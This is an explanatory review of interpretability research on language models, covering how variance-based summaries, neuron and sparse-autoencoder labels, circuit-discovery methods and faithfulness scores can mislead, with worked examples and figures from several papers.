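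Real networks can also store important information in directions with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network without attention to answer two questions about a list of 32 bits. The easy question was the value of one particular bit, and the hard one was whether the number of 1s among four other bits was odd or even. The network learned to answer both perfectly on lists it had not seen, and its output needed both answers equally. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy answer explained over 50% of the variance and the hard answer only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in a follow-up, *Representation biases*.

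When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It beat chance on the hard question only when they kept at least four. In the full network, pushing the activations along the direction for the hard answer reversed that answer on every test input without changing the easy one, and this took a smaller push than reversing the easy answer did. How much the activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to how much the output depends on that variation.

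Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap partly to the order of learning. Networks learn easy properties sooner and represent them more strongly. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. A hard property can also be computed in several different ways, which spreads its representation over more directions. When they allowed for both factors, the gap disappeared. Rarity had a similar effect. Properties present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network had learned all of them perfectly.

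Networks don't always represent the easier property more strongly. Some networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, represented the hard property slightly more strongly. In one experiment with images, a common type of vision network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore can't assume that the directions they discard hold the complicated properties, or that the directions they keep hold the important properties.

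These findings could plausibly explain the bracket results, but neither paper tested this explanation on the bracket models. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which favours whatever varies most.

### Whether more varied data would help

Friedman and colleagues think building the summary from a wider range of inputs would help in some cases. For example, if no sentence in the sample reaches depth 12, no cluster centre can represent that depth, and adding sentences that do might fix the problem.

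More data is less likely to help if the sample already contains the relevant direction and the method discards it for being small. In the experiment with two questions, both answers varied equally often in the data, but the top two directions still missed one. The four-dimensional copy likewise failed on fresh sentences from the same distribution as the sample of 1,000 bracket sentences.

Keeping more directions would help in both cases, but no fixed number is always enough. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to answer more easy questions, the hard answer moved further down the ranking. A researcher can instead test what the discarded directions do by removing them and checking whether the model's outputs change on the kinds of input that matter, if those are available.

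A summary can also stay accurate when the inputs change. Friedman and colleagues trained a model to turn commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions, then tested it on commands that combined "jump" with other words, although "jump" had appeared only on its own in training. The simplified copies matched the original model about as well on these commands as on ones like those in training. Earlier work had found that models which succeed at this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so the model probably processed the new commands using directions that the summary already included. There was a small gap between the copies and the original on commands that required longer outputs than those in training.

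### Labelling a neuron by its strongest examples

Researchers also summarise a neuron's activations in words by running the network on many texts, finding the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and labelling the neuron with what those texts have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed early on how much such a label can depend on the choice of texts in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources and examined neurons in its last layer.

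Neuron 221 is the paper's main example. Among Quora questions, it responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and opened with a date. In novels, they showed a character taking an object out of a pocket or case. A researcher who had used only one of these sources would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

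To find out how common this was, the researchers had two people look for a pattern in each group of ten sentences. Both people found one in 20 of 25 groups that had strongly activated a neuron (80%), but in only 4 of 29 randomly chosen groups (14%). The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. For random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, both people found a pattern in 27 of 33 groups (82%). Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that the network used that neuron or direction for anything in particular. The samples are small, but the difference from randomly chosen sentences is large.

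Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Sentences from the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction lie in different places for each source. Nearby sentences also tend to have similar meanings, so the ten farthest along a direction often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns, with one annotator finding 0.56 per group and another 1.6.

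Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is still much more than chance would produce, since a random ordering gives a steady trend in even one dataset only 1.7% of the time. The researchers therefore distinguish global concepts, which hold in every dataset, from concepts that a direction tracks only within one.

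Their advice was to test labels on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own findings may avoid the illusion because its examples come from the Pile, a large mixture of different kinds of text, and because it studies neurons that promote a particular next word. But it accepts that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one part of the Pile.

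### Automatic labels and their scores

Language models now do most of this labelling. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each label, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on a few texts, then measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8.

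They wrote new sentences containing words that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for other sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active in only 64% of the cases that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels with higher original scores did no better on the new test.

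The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Only a text that mentions 2001 would expose the mistake. If one text in 1,000 does, the chance of finding one among five random texts is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

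Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the output changed as the label implied. They found no evidence that single neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output. The concepts may be spread over many neurons, which is one reason researchers turned to the features of sparse autoencoders.

Labels for these features have part of the same problem. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared labels written from a feature's strongest examples with labels written from examples across its whole range. It scored them by detection, in which a second language model reads the label and judges which texts activate the feature. Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Their median detection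 score was slightly lower, at 0.72 against 0.74, where guessing gives about 0.5. A test confined to strong activations would not have revealed the difference. The automatic score in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, uses 14 texts per feature, of which 10 are random, 2 are the strongest examples and 2 are sampled in a way that favours strong activations.

### Automatic labels on other text

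Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered less than the work on BERT suggests. Median detection scores were 0.74 with one large collection of web text and 0.76 with the Pile. But the scores of individual features can change between datasets even when the medians are similar, and later work suggests that they do.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored the same features separately on the Pile, on another collection of web text called C4, on Wikipedia and on computer code. For the smaller of their two language models, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. To see whether individual features kept their scores, they used a measure of reliability:

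reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A reliability of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and a reliability near 0 means that a feature's score in one test barely predicts its score in another. For detection across the four collections, reliability was 0.15 in the smaller model and 0.41 in the larger one.

Some of this may reflect real differences, because a feature that responds to one kind of text can be hard to score on another. But reliability was just as low, at 0.18 and 0.07, when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection. It rose to 0.82 and 0.93 when they kept the examples and only reworded the labels, so much of the instability comes from which texts are sampled. A drop in a feature's score on new text is therefore weak evidence that its label has failed, unless repeated samples of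 the old text give steady scores.

These results extend the warning about BERT, but the labels differed less than the three readings of neuron 221. By automatic measures of similarity, labels written for the same feature under different conditions stayed close in meaning. Those measures are coarse, and two labels can score as similar while predicting different activations. Van der Ben and colleagues also wrote a new label for each collection, so their figures don't show how well a label based on web text would work on code.

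Some published labels fail more plainly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes as responding to instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature at all, but texts written to fit a narrower label about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* chose these cases to promote its own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up the four features that mattered most in its experiments on selecting training data. Neuronpedia had no recorded examples for three of them, and the examples for the fourth did not clearly match its label.

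*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better test. It writes labels from one set of articles and tests them on another, using examples from every quarter of a feature's activation range. It also includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being labelled. A vague label such as "programming" might do well against random text, but it would do poorly at separating two features that both respond to code.

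Labels can also fit text other than the examples they were based on. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labelled features that help to detect false statements, then checked the labels on text from the autoencoder's own training data. GPT-5's predictions of the features' activations correlated at 0.67 with the real activations. This probably overstates the labels' accuracy somewhat, because GPT-5 could see which three words had activated each feature most.

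Generalising to a new subject area can be harder. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) studied neurons whose activity predicts when a language model will make something up. Across five models, classifiers based on these neurons scored an average of 0.783 in the subject area they were trained on and 0.563 in other areas (chance is 0.5). They transferred fairly well between law and science, scoring about 0.7, but classifiers trained on code scored close to chance in every other area. The label "hallucination neuron" is therefore too broad for neurons identified in a single subject area. The same neurons might still contribute to errors in other areas, since a classifier can also fail by giving the right neurons the wrong weights.

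## Do circuits found on one set of inputs explain other inputs?

Researchers choose the parts of a circuit by intervening on the network, so a circuit is supported by causal evidence, unlike a summary of activations. But they run these interventions on particular prompts, and the network may use different parts on other prompts.

### How researchers find a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, patching backward from the output through the layers. Programs now do most of this work. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects one component to a later one if the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and models with seven or eight billion parameters have about a million.

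Most search methods need a clean and a corrupted version of every prompt, as activation patching does. Patching an edge is more precise than patching a component, because only one later component receives the corrupted value. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that researchers have mostly limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks because pairs of clean and corrupted prompts are hard to write.

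ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts with the whole graph and tries to remove one edge at a time. It patches the edge with its corrupted value and leaves the edge out if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The search is slow because it runs the model once for every edge. Its result can also depend on small differences in the data, since each removal changes the effect measured for the next edge.

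Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) × gradient at v

where the gradient is the rate at which the model's task score changes as v's input changes. Both factors are lists of numbers, so EAP multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. This assumes that the task score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one.

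The assumption fails when the response levels off. Suppose the task score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 2.5, then stays flat. If the clean activation is 4 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the score by 2.5. EAP uses the gradient at 4, which is 0, so it estimates that patching has no effect. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. The gradients at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the estimated drop is 4 × 0.5 = 2, much closer to the true 2.5. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG and found that its circuits were more faithful than EAP's, although both methods recovered most of the components that earlier researchers had found by intervention.

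With either gradient method, researchers average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the highest-ranked edges, often the top 5%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object that this averaging relies on the assumption that the network processes every prompt in the dataset the same way. An edge that scores 1 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.2 on every prompt, even if the network needs the first edge to handle that tenth.

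### The faithfulness score

To test a circuit, researchers patch every edge outside it with corrupted values and measure how much of the network's behaviour remains. Rai and colleagues use a common version of the faithfulness score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, G is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. If m is 3.5 for G, 0.5 for ∅ and 2.9 for C, the score is (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8.

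A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the network does, and a score below 0 means it does worse than the empty circuit. The score becomes unstable when the full network barely beats the empty circuit, because the denominator is close to zero. It is also an average, so it can hide failures on individual prompts. Seth and colleagues note that the score depends on the kind of ablation, enough to reverse the ranking of discovery methods in some comparisons.

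### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

Makou and colleagues describe two early tests of the IOI circuit on unfamiliar prompts, both from 2024. In one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso evaluated the circuit on ordinary and adversarially chosen inputs, and showed that it can fail systematically even on harmless inputs. In the other, Nainani and colleagues used prompts on which the published algorithm should break down, but found that the circuit generalised to them, keeping all its components and needing only some extra edges from the input. They also found that mean ablation can inflate the circuit's performance relative to the full model, so a good score on changed prompts may partly reflect the ablation.

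Figures from Rai and colleagues also suggest that a circuit's components can carry over to new prompts even when the verbal account of their function does not. They added a remark about Mary to the IOI sentence, which leaves the three-step rule without an answer. GPT-2 small was right on only 68% of these prompts. The circuit found on ordinary IOI prompts scored 0.61 on them, slightly above the 0.56 of a circuit found on the altered prompts. Researchers therefore need to test the components and the verbal account separately.

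### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues began with two tasks that plainly require the network to do different things. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt puts items in boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, using arithmetic prompts, entity-binding prompts and an even mixture of the two. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

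| Prompts used in the search | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which is good evidence that the model solves the two tasks differently. Yet the search on mixed prompts produced one circuit that scores at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The search had mostly combined parts of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the high scores.

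The mixed circuit is the same size as the arithmetic circuit and scores just as well on arithmetic, but it contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges (28% plus 15%). Most of the arithmetic circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, or at least replaceable.

The result held for all ten task pairs the researchers tested with EAP-IG across three models, and every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. It was less reliable with EAP. On the same mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, EAP produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only arithmetic. The procedure therefore risks combining mechanisms, but doesn't always do so.

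A mixed circuit works on more inputs, which helps if the goal is only to reproduce the network's outputs. But it misleads anyone who describes it as a single algorithm and uses that description to make predictions.

### Variants of a single task

A network may use different mechanisms within what a researcher regards as one task. This is more worrying than differences between addition and entity binding, which nobody would deliberately treat as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one feature at a time, such as the number of people in the sentence, the order of the names, or whether the characters have names or are called "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new prompts from other variants.

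They compared each visiting circuit with the variant's own circuit. If circuit i visits variant j, its shortfall is

shortfall = score of circuit j on variant j − score of circuit i on variant j

Some shortfall could arise by chance from the choice of test prompts. To allow for this, they resampled each variant's test prompts 2,000 times in pairs and recorded the difference between the two scores for that variant's own circuit. The noise floor was the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceeded, typically about 0.06. A transfer failed if its shortfall was larger than the noise floors of both variants.

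| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list, every circuit worked on every variant.

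One of the largest failures came from changing which item the prompt asks about. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompts listed eight items in eight boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.80 on those questions, between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the second to seventh items, and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit found on questions about the eighth item scored 0.93 on those questions and at least 0.86 on questions about each of the other items. (The paper's main text says that the first circuit fell from 0.93, but its full table gives that figure for the eighth item's circuit.)

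A researcher who studied only questions about the first item would have found a circuit that worked on new prompts of the same kind, and even at the next six positions, but broke down at the last one. According to Rai and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had earlier found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, which is an independent reason to think that this task has no single circuit.

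The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One mechanism may include the other, the two may overlap, or one circuit may be poor. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on three-item lists scored 0.41 on those lists, and the circuits for all other list lengths scored higher on them. Any pair that includes such a weak circuit will tend to look like a one-way transfer, whatever mechanisms the model uses.

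The test also fails a circuit only for scoring too low. The circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.55 on three-item lists, which counts as a pass even though the circuit favours the right answer much more strongly than the network does. If the circuit is meant to match the network, a score that high is also a mismatch.

The seven pairs that failed both ways are the strongest evidence. In IOI, the pair that changes names to letters failed both ways in all three models, with shortfalls of 0.27 and 0.13 in GPT-2 small against a noise floor of 0.04. But in three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall was below 0.08 and only slightly above the noise floor. The noise floor also accounts only for differences between samples of test prompts, and not for the different circuit that a second search on the same variant might have found.

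### Grouping prompts before the search

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by how the network seems to process them, then searching for a circuit in each group. For each prompt, they score every edge with EAP-IG, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and compress the resulting list into 20 numbers. They then group similar prompts with a standard clustering method and search for circuits as before. The program receives no labels for the tasks or variants.

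The grouping worked well for mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for groups of IOI prompts scored highly on IOI prompts and near zero on most sequence-completion prompts, and the circuits for groups of sequence-completion prompts showed the opposite pattern. Circuits for random groups of the same prompts worked on both tasks, so they did not distinguish between them.

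Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways, grouping by edge scores put most prompts in groups made up mainly of their own variant. The circuits found in those groups showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs and a partial division in one more. Circuits from random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random.

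On these smaller mixtures, the method's own rule for choosing the number of groups tended to produce about ten when there were only two or three variants. The researchers therefore supplied the right number, which someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know. Because the groups depend on the gradient estimates, an error in those estimates affects both the sorting and the circuits.

Rai and colleagues have no settled way to assign a new prompt to a group, which is the most serious gap for predicting behaviour on new inputs. Someone with seven circuits must know which one applies before using it to make a prediction. Grouping also cannot reveal a mechanism that no prompt in the dataset triggers. If the prompts cover only the first seven items, no group will represent the eighth.

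### Circuits that look different but do the same job

Makou and colleagues asked a related question and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. The model had to copy from a repeated sequence, so after A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, it should produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, whose centres ranged from roughly 2 to 100 occurrences per million in the training text, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set mixed the bands in their natural proportions.

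They ran ACDC three times for each set of words, with a fresh sample each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. The smallest model was right only 30% to 67% of the time, but the others were right at least 92.9% of the time on every set.

In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different word-frequency bands came from running the search again on new samples, and hardly any came from word frequency. Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for repeated searches within a single band. Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The circuits had looked specialised because two from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands in all five models, and the circuits for rare words were larger in the four bigger models.

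The researchers then tested every circuit on every band. In the largest model, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others. The gap was similar in the other models. Repeated searches within one band also produced interchangeable circuits, whose accuracy on each other's test prompts was between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on their own prompts. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the model's five circuits recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

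A further test is weaker evidence than it appears. Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five circuits, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. In the largest model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. The researchers also report elsewhere that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. They therefore probably added all the remaining edges of each circuit, rather than only those unique to one band. If so, the test measures how well whole circuits transfer, which they had already measured.

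They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. The swaps worked best late in the network, where the activations at the final position may already contain the answer. The swaps show that the models represent answers in the same form for rare and common words, but they don't show that the models compute those answers in the same way.

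### Could these tests have found a difference?

A failure to find specialisation means little if the tests couldn't have detected it. Makou and colleagues therefore built a positive control, a case where they knew the right answer. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and recall a memorised pairing. The prompt's first token determined which rule applied. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, switching off attention heads damaged only the copying, and switching off MLP blocks damaged only the recall, so the two rules used different components.

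The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between searches, with a ratio of 0.999. Circuits for different rules averaged 57.7% accuracy on each other's prompts, in a test with two possible answers. Their overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. The control shows that the tests can find a large, clean separation. Mechanisms that share many components, as they may in a model trained on ordinary text, would be harder to tell apart.

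The other check is statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The researchers estimate that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an average home advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The estimate treats each model's 15 comparisons as independent, but they share circuits, so the true power is uncertain. The test found a home advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used zero ablation, so they attributed it to resample ablation. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models' performance almost to chance, which left little room for any advantage to appear.

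Circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits for common words were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer words, compared with an average of about 83% for the circuits made for those prompts. Circuits for rarer words did as well on common words as the circuits made for common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more edges. Under the rule used by Rai and colleagues, this pattern would probably count as a one-way transfer.

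A smaller repetition with a grammar task supported the main finding but not this pattern. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". Circuits again differed and transferred well, but those for rare words were not consistently larger, and the direction of the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models.

### When a difference between circuits matters

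The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether they can replace each other. Among the pairs that Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 when both transfers succeeded and 0.55 when only one did. It fell to 0.45 when neither did, but that is still higher than the overlap between some of the interchangeable Pythia circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* had already recommended comparing mechanisms by faithfulness rather than overlap.

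The experiments also changed the inputs in different ways. A model can copy a rare word and a common word by the same steps, so there was little reason to expect two mechanisms. Asking about the last item in a list may give the model another way to find the answer, because it could rely on that item's position next to the question. Replacing names with letters may also give it another way.

If a circuit fails on a variant of its prompts and the variant's own circuit succeeds, that failure is better evidence of a different mechanism than a difference in structure between the two circuits. It shows directly that the network relies on edges for the new prompts that the original circuit lacks. Those edges may belong to a different mechanism, or they may belong to the same one and have been dropped by the search because the original prompts hardly used them. The second explanation is less likely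 if each circuit fails badly on the other's prompts, since each must then lack something that the other has.

Successful transfer is less informative about mechanism. The circuit for arithmetic and entity binding works on both tasks because it contains parts of two mechanisms, and an oversized circuit for one variant could work on another for the same reason. The same components can also perform different computations on different inputs. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which an attention head kept its general role in IOI but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

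A circuit can also appear to transfer because the test includes connections that aren't part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that contributes an edge to the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five circuits by 85 percentage points. Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the selected edges during testing. They also recommend running the search at least three times and retaining the edges that most runs select.

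Applying that advice to the seven pairs that failed both ways would make them much more informative. If every circuit from several searches on one variant failed on the other, an unlucky search could no longer explain the failure. The small shortfalls, such as 0.06 against a noise floor of 0.05, might disappear when the searches are repeated. The drop to 0.27 on the eighth item is much larger than any difference between repeated searches in the Pythia experiments, although those used a different task and a different measure of accuracy.

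## Why a high faithfulness score can favour the wrong circuit

Researchers compare circuits by their faithfulness scores, which they compute by overriding most of the network. The components inside the circuit still read from the residual stream, so they receive inputs that might never occur in the intact network. A circuit can therefore score well because it works on these inputs, whether or not it captures what the network normally does.

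### What the kept components receive

Suppose a component adds a signal s to a background value b and outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 4, or 0 if it doesn't. The signal is 3 when "Mary" is the answer and 1 when it isn't, and the background is always 2. In the intact network, the component outputs 1 for "Mary" and 0 otherwise. A researcher proposes a circuit that keeps the connection carrying s and drops the one carrying b. Mean and resample ablation both supply b = 2, so the circuit gives the same outputs as the intact network. Zero ablation supplies b = 0, so the component always outputs 0 and the circuit appears to fail.

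Which result is right depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain where the background comes from. Miller and colleagues warned about this early on, using a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so the correct circuit was known. At each position the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which removes that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it in place. Earlier researchers had run three discovery programs with resample ablation but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, so all three programs seemed to make mistakes. When the results were compared with the circuit required under resample ablation, all three were perfect.

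Miller and colleagues also retested the published IOI circuit, which originally recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They kept the circuit the same and varied the test, for example by ablating edges instead of whole components, or every position in the sentence instead of selected ones. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same method.

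Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the faithfulness score. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 137.5%.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Unstable scores would do little harm if the best circuit still ranked first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ranking changes too. They used four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with an end later than its start), Acronym (predicting an acronym's letters) and Docstring (completing the documentation of a Python function). They also used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark whose makers specified each model's mechanism in advance.

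The researchers created rivals to a published circuit by removing some of its edges at random and adding the same number from outside it. They kept the rivals the same size because a larger circuit would normally reproduce more of the network's behaviour. The IOI circuit has 963 edges, so a 20% edit swaps 193 of them. The researchers computed two numbers for each circuit.

- F is the faithfulness score. It compares the circuit's output probabilities with the network's on 100 validation prompts, using a standard measure of distance between distributions called KL divergence. F is the average distance with a minus sign, so higher is better. They computed it with resample, mean and zero ablation.
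- Q is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network on 100 other prompts. They always computed it with resample ablation, using activations from three donor prompts for each test prompt.

If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, then F misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The table covers pairs of edited circuits. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of them. The figures in brackets are the average loss of Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher F in the misranked pairs.

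| Task | F with resample ablation | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing between circuits by F with zero ablation was slightly worse than chance. For this task only, Q counts correct completions rather than agreement with the network, so reproducing the network's mistakes does not raise a circuit's Q.

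Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that discovery programs had found. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (which uses training to choose the edges to keep) 30 times on each task. With resample ablation on the four language-model tasks, F ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

The average loss in these misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. Each Q is calculated from 300 trials (100 prompts with three donors each), so in a task with one answer per prompt, one point equals three answers. Many of the circuits were almost tied, and some pairs could well swap order on new prompts. Large mistakes occurred among the edited circuits, but mostly with zero ablation, where 65% of misrankings on the four language-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 12% with resample ablation.

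### Q also depends on an intervention

Measuring Q also requires replacing everything outside the circuit, so Q doesn't measure the intact mechanism directly. When F uses resample ablation, the kept components are exposed to the same kind of replacement in both measurements, so distorted inputs can't be the whole reason Q and F disagree.

The two scores also measure different things. If the network gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49% and the circuit reverses them, the KL divergence is under 0.001, but the circuit's answer differs from the network's. If the network gives 90% and 10% and the circuit gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.23, but the answer is the same. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings needn't match. They repeated the comparison with scores based on logit and probability differences and found similar rates of misranking, but those scores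 don't count matching answers either.

When F uses zero ablation, the disagreement is between two kinds of intervention, and the misranking rule takes the resample ablation result as correct. The published IOI circuit gives some support for that choice, since its Q is 99% and falls to an average of 48% after random swaps of three quarters of its edges. But the published Docstring circuit has a Q of only 34%, and the circuits from three of the four discovery programs score slightly higher on average. Either the published Docstring circuit leaves out a great deal, or resample ablation disrupts it.

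The InterpBench models give better evidence, because their mechanisms are known. In one of them, F with zero ablation was higher for 129 of 180 randomly edited circuits than for the true one, although their Q was on average 61 points lower. With resample ablation, this happened twice. In each of the ten models, resample ablation misranked the true circuit in at most 9.3% of comparisons, and the average loss was at most 0.34 points. These results are strong evidence against zero ablation. Resample ablation usually ranked the true circuit correctly, and its worst errors were in comparisons between two edited circuits.

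### Restoring signals from the intact network

Geng and colleagues also tested whether distorted inputs cause misranking. They chose 100 pairs of circuits that F misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points. While testing both circuits in a pair, they restored some of the excluded connections to their values in the intact network and left the rest replaced. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. They counted a pair as repaired if any selection made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts.

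This repaired 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resample ablation. In 60 cases a selection of the smallest size was enough, and it typically restored 17 connections into a single component.

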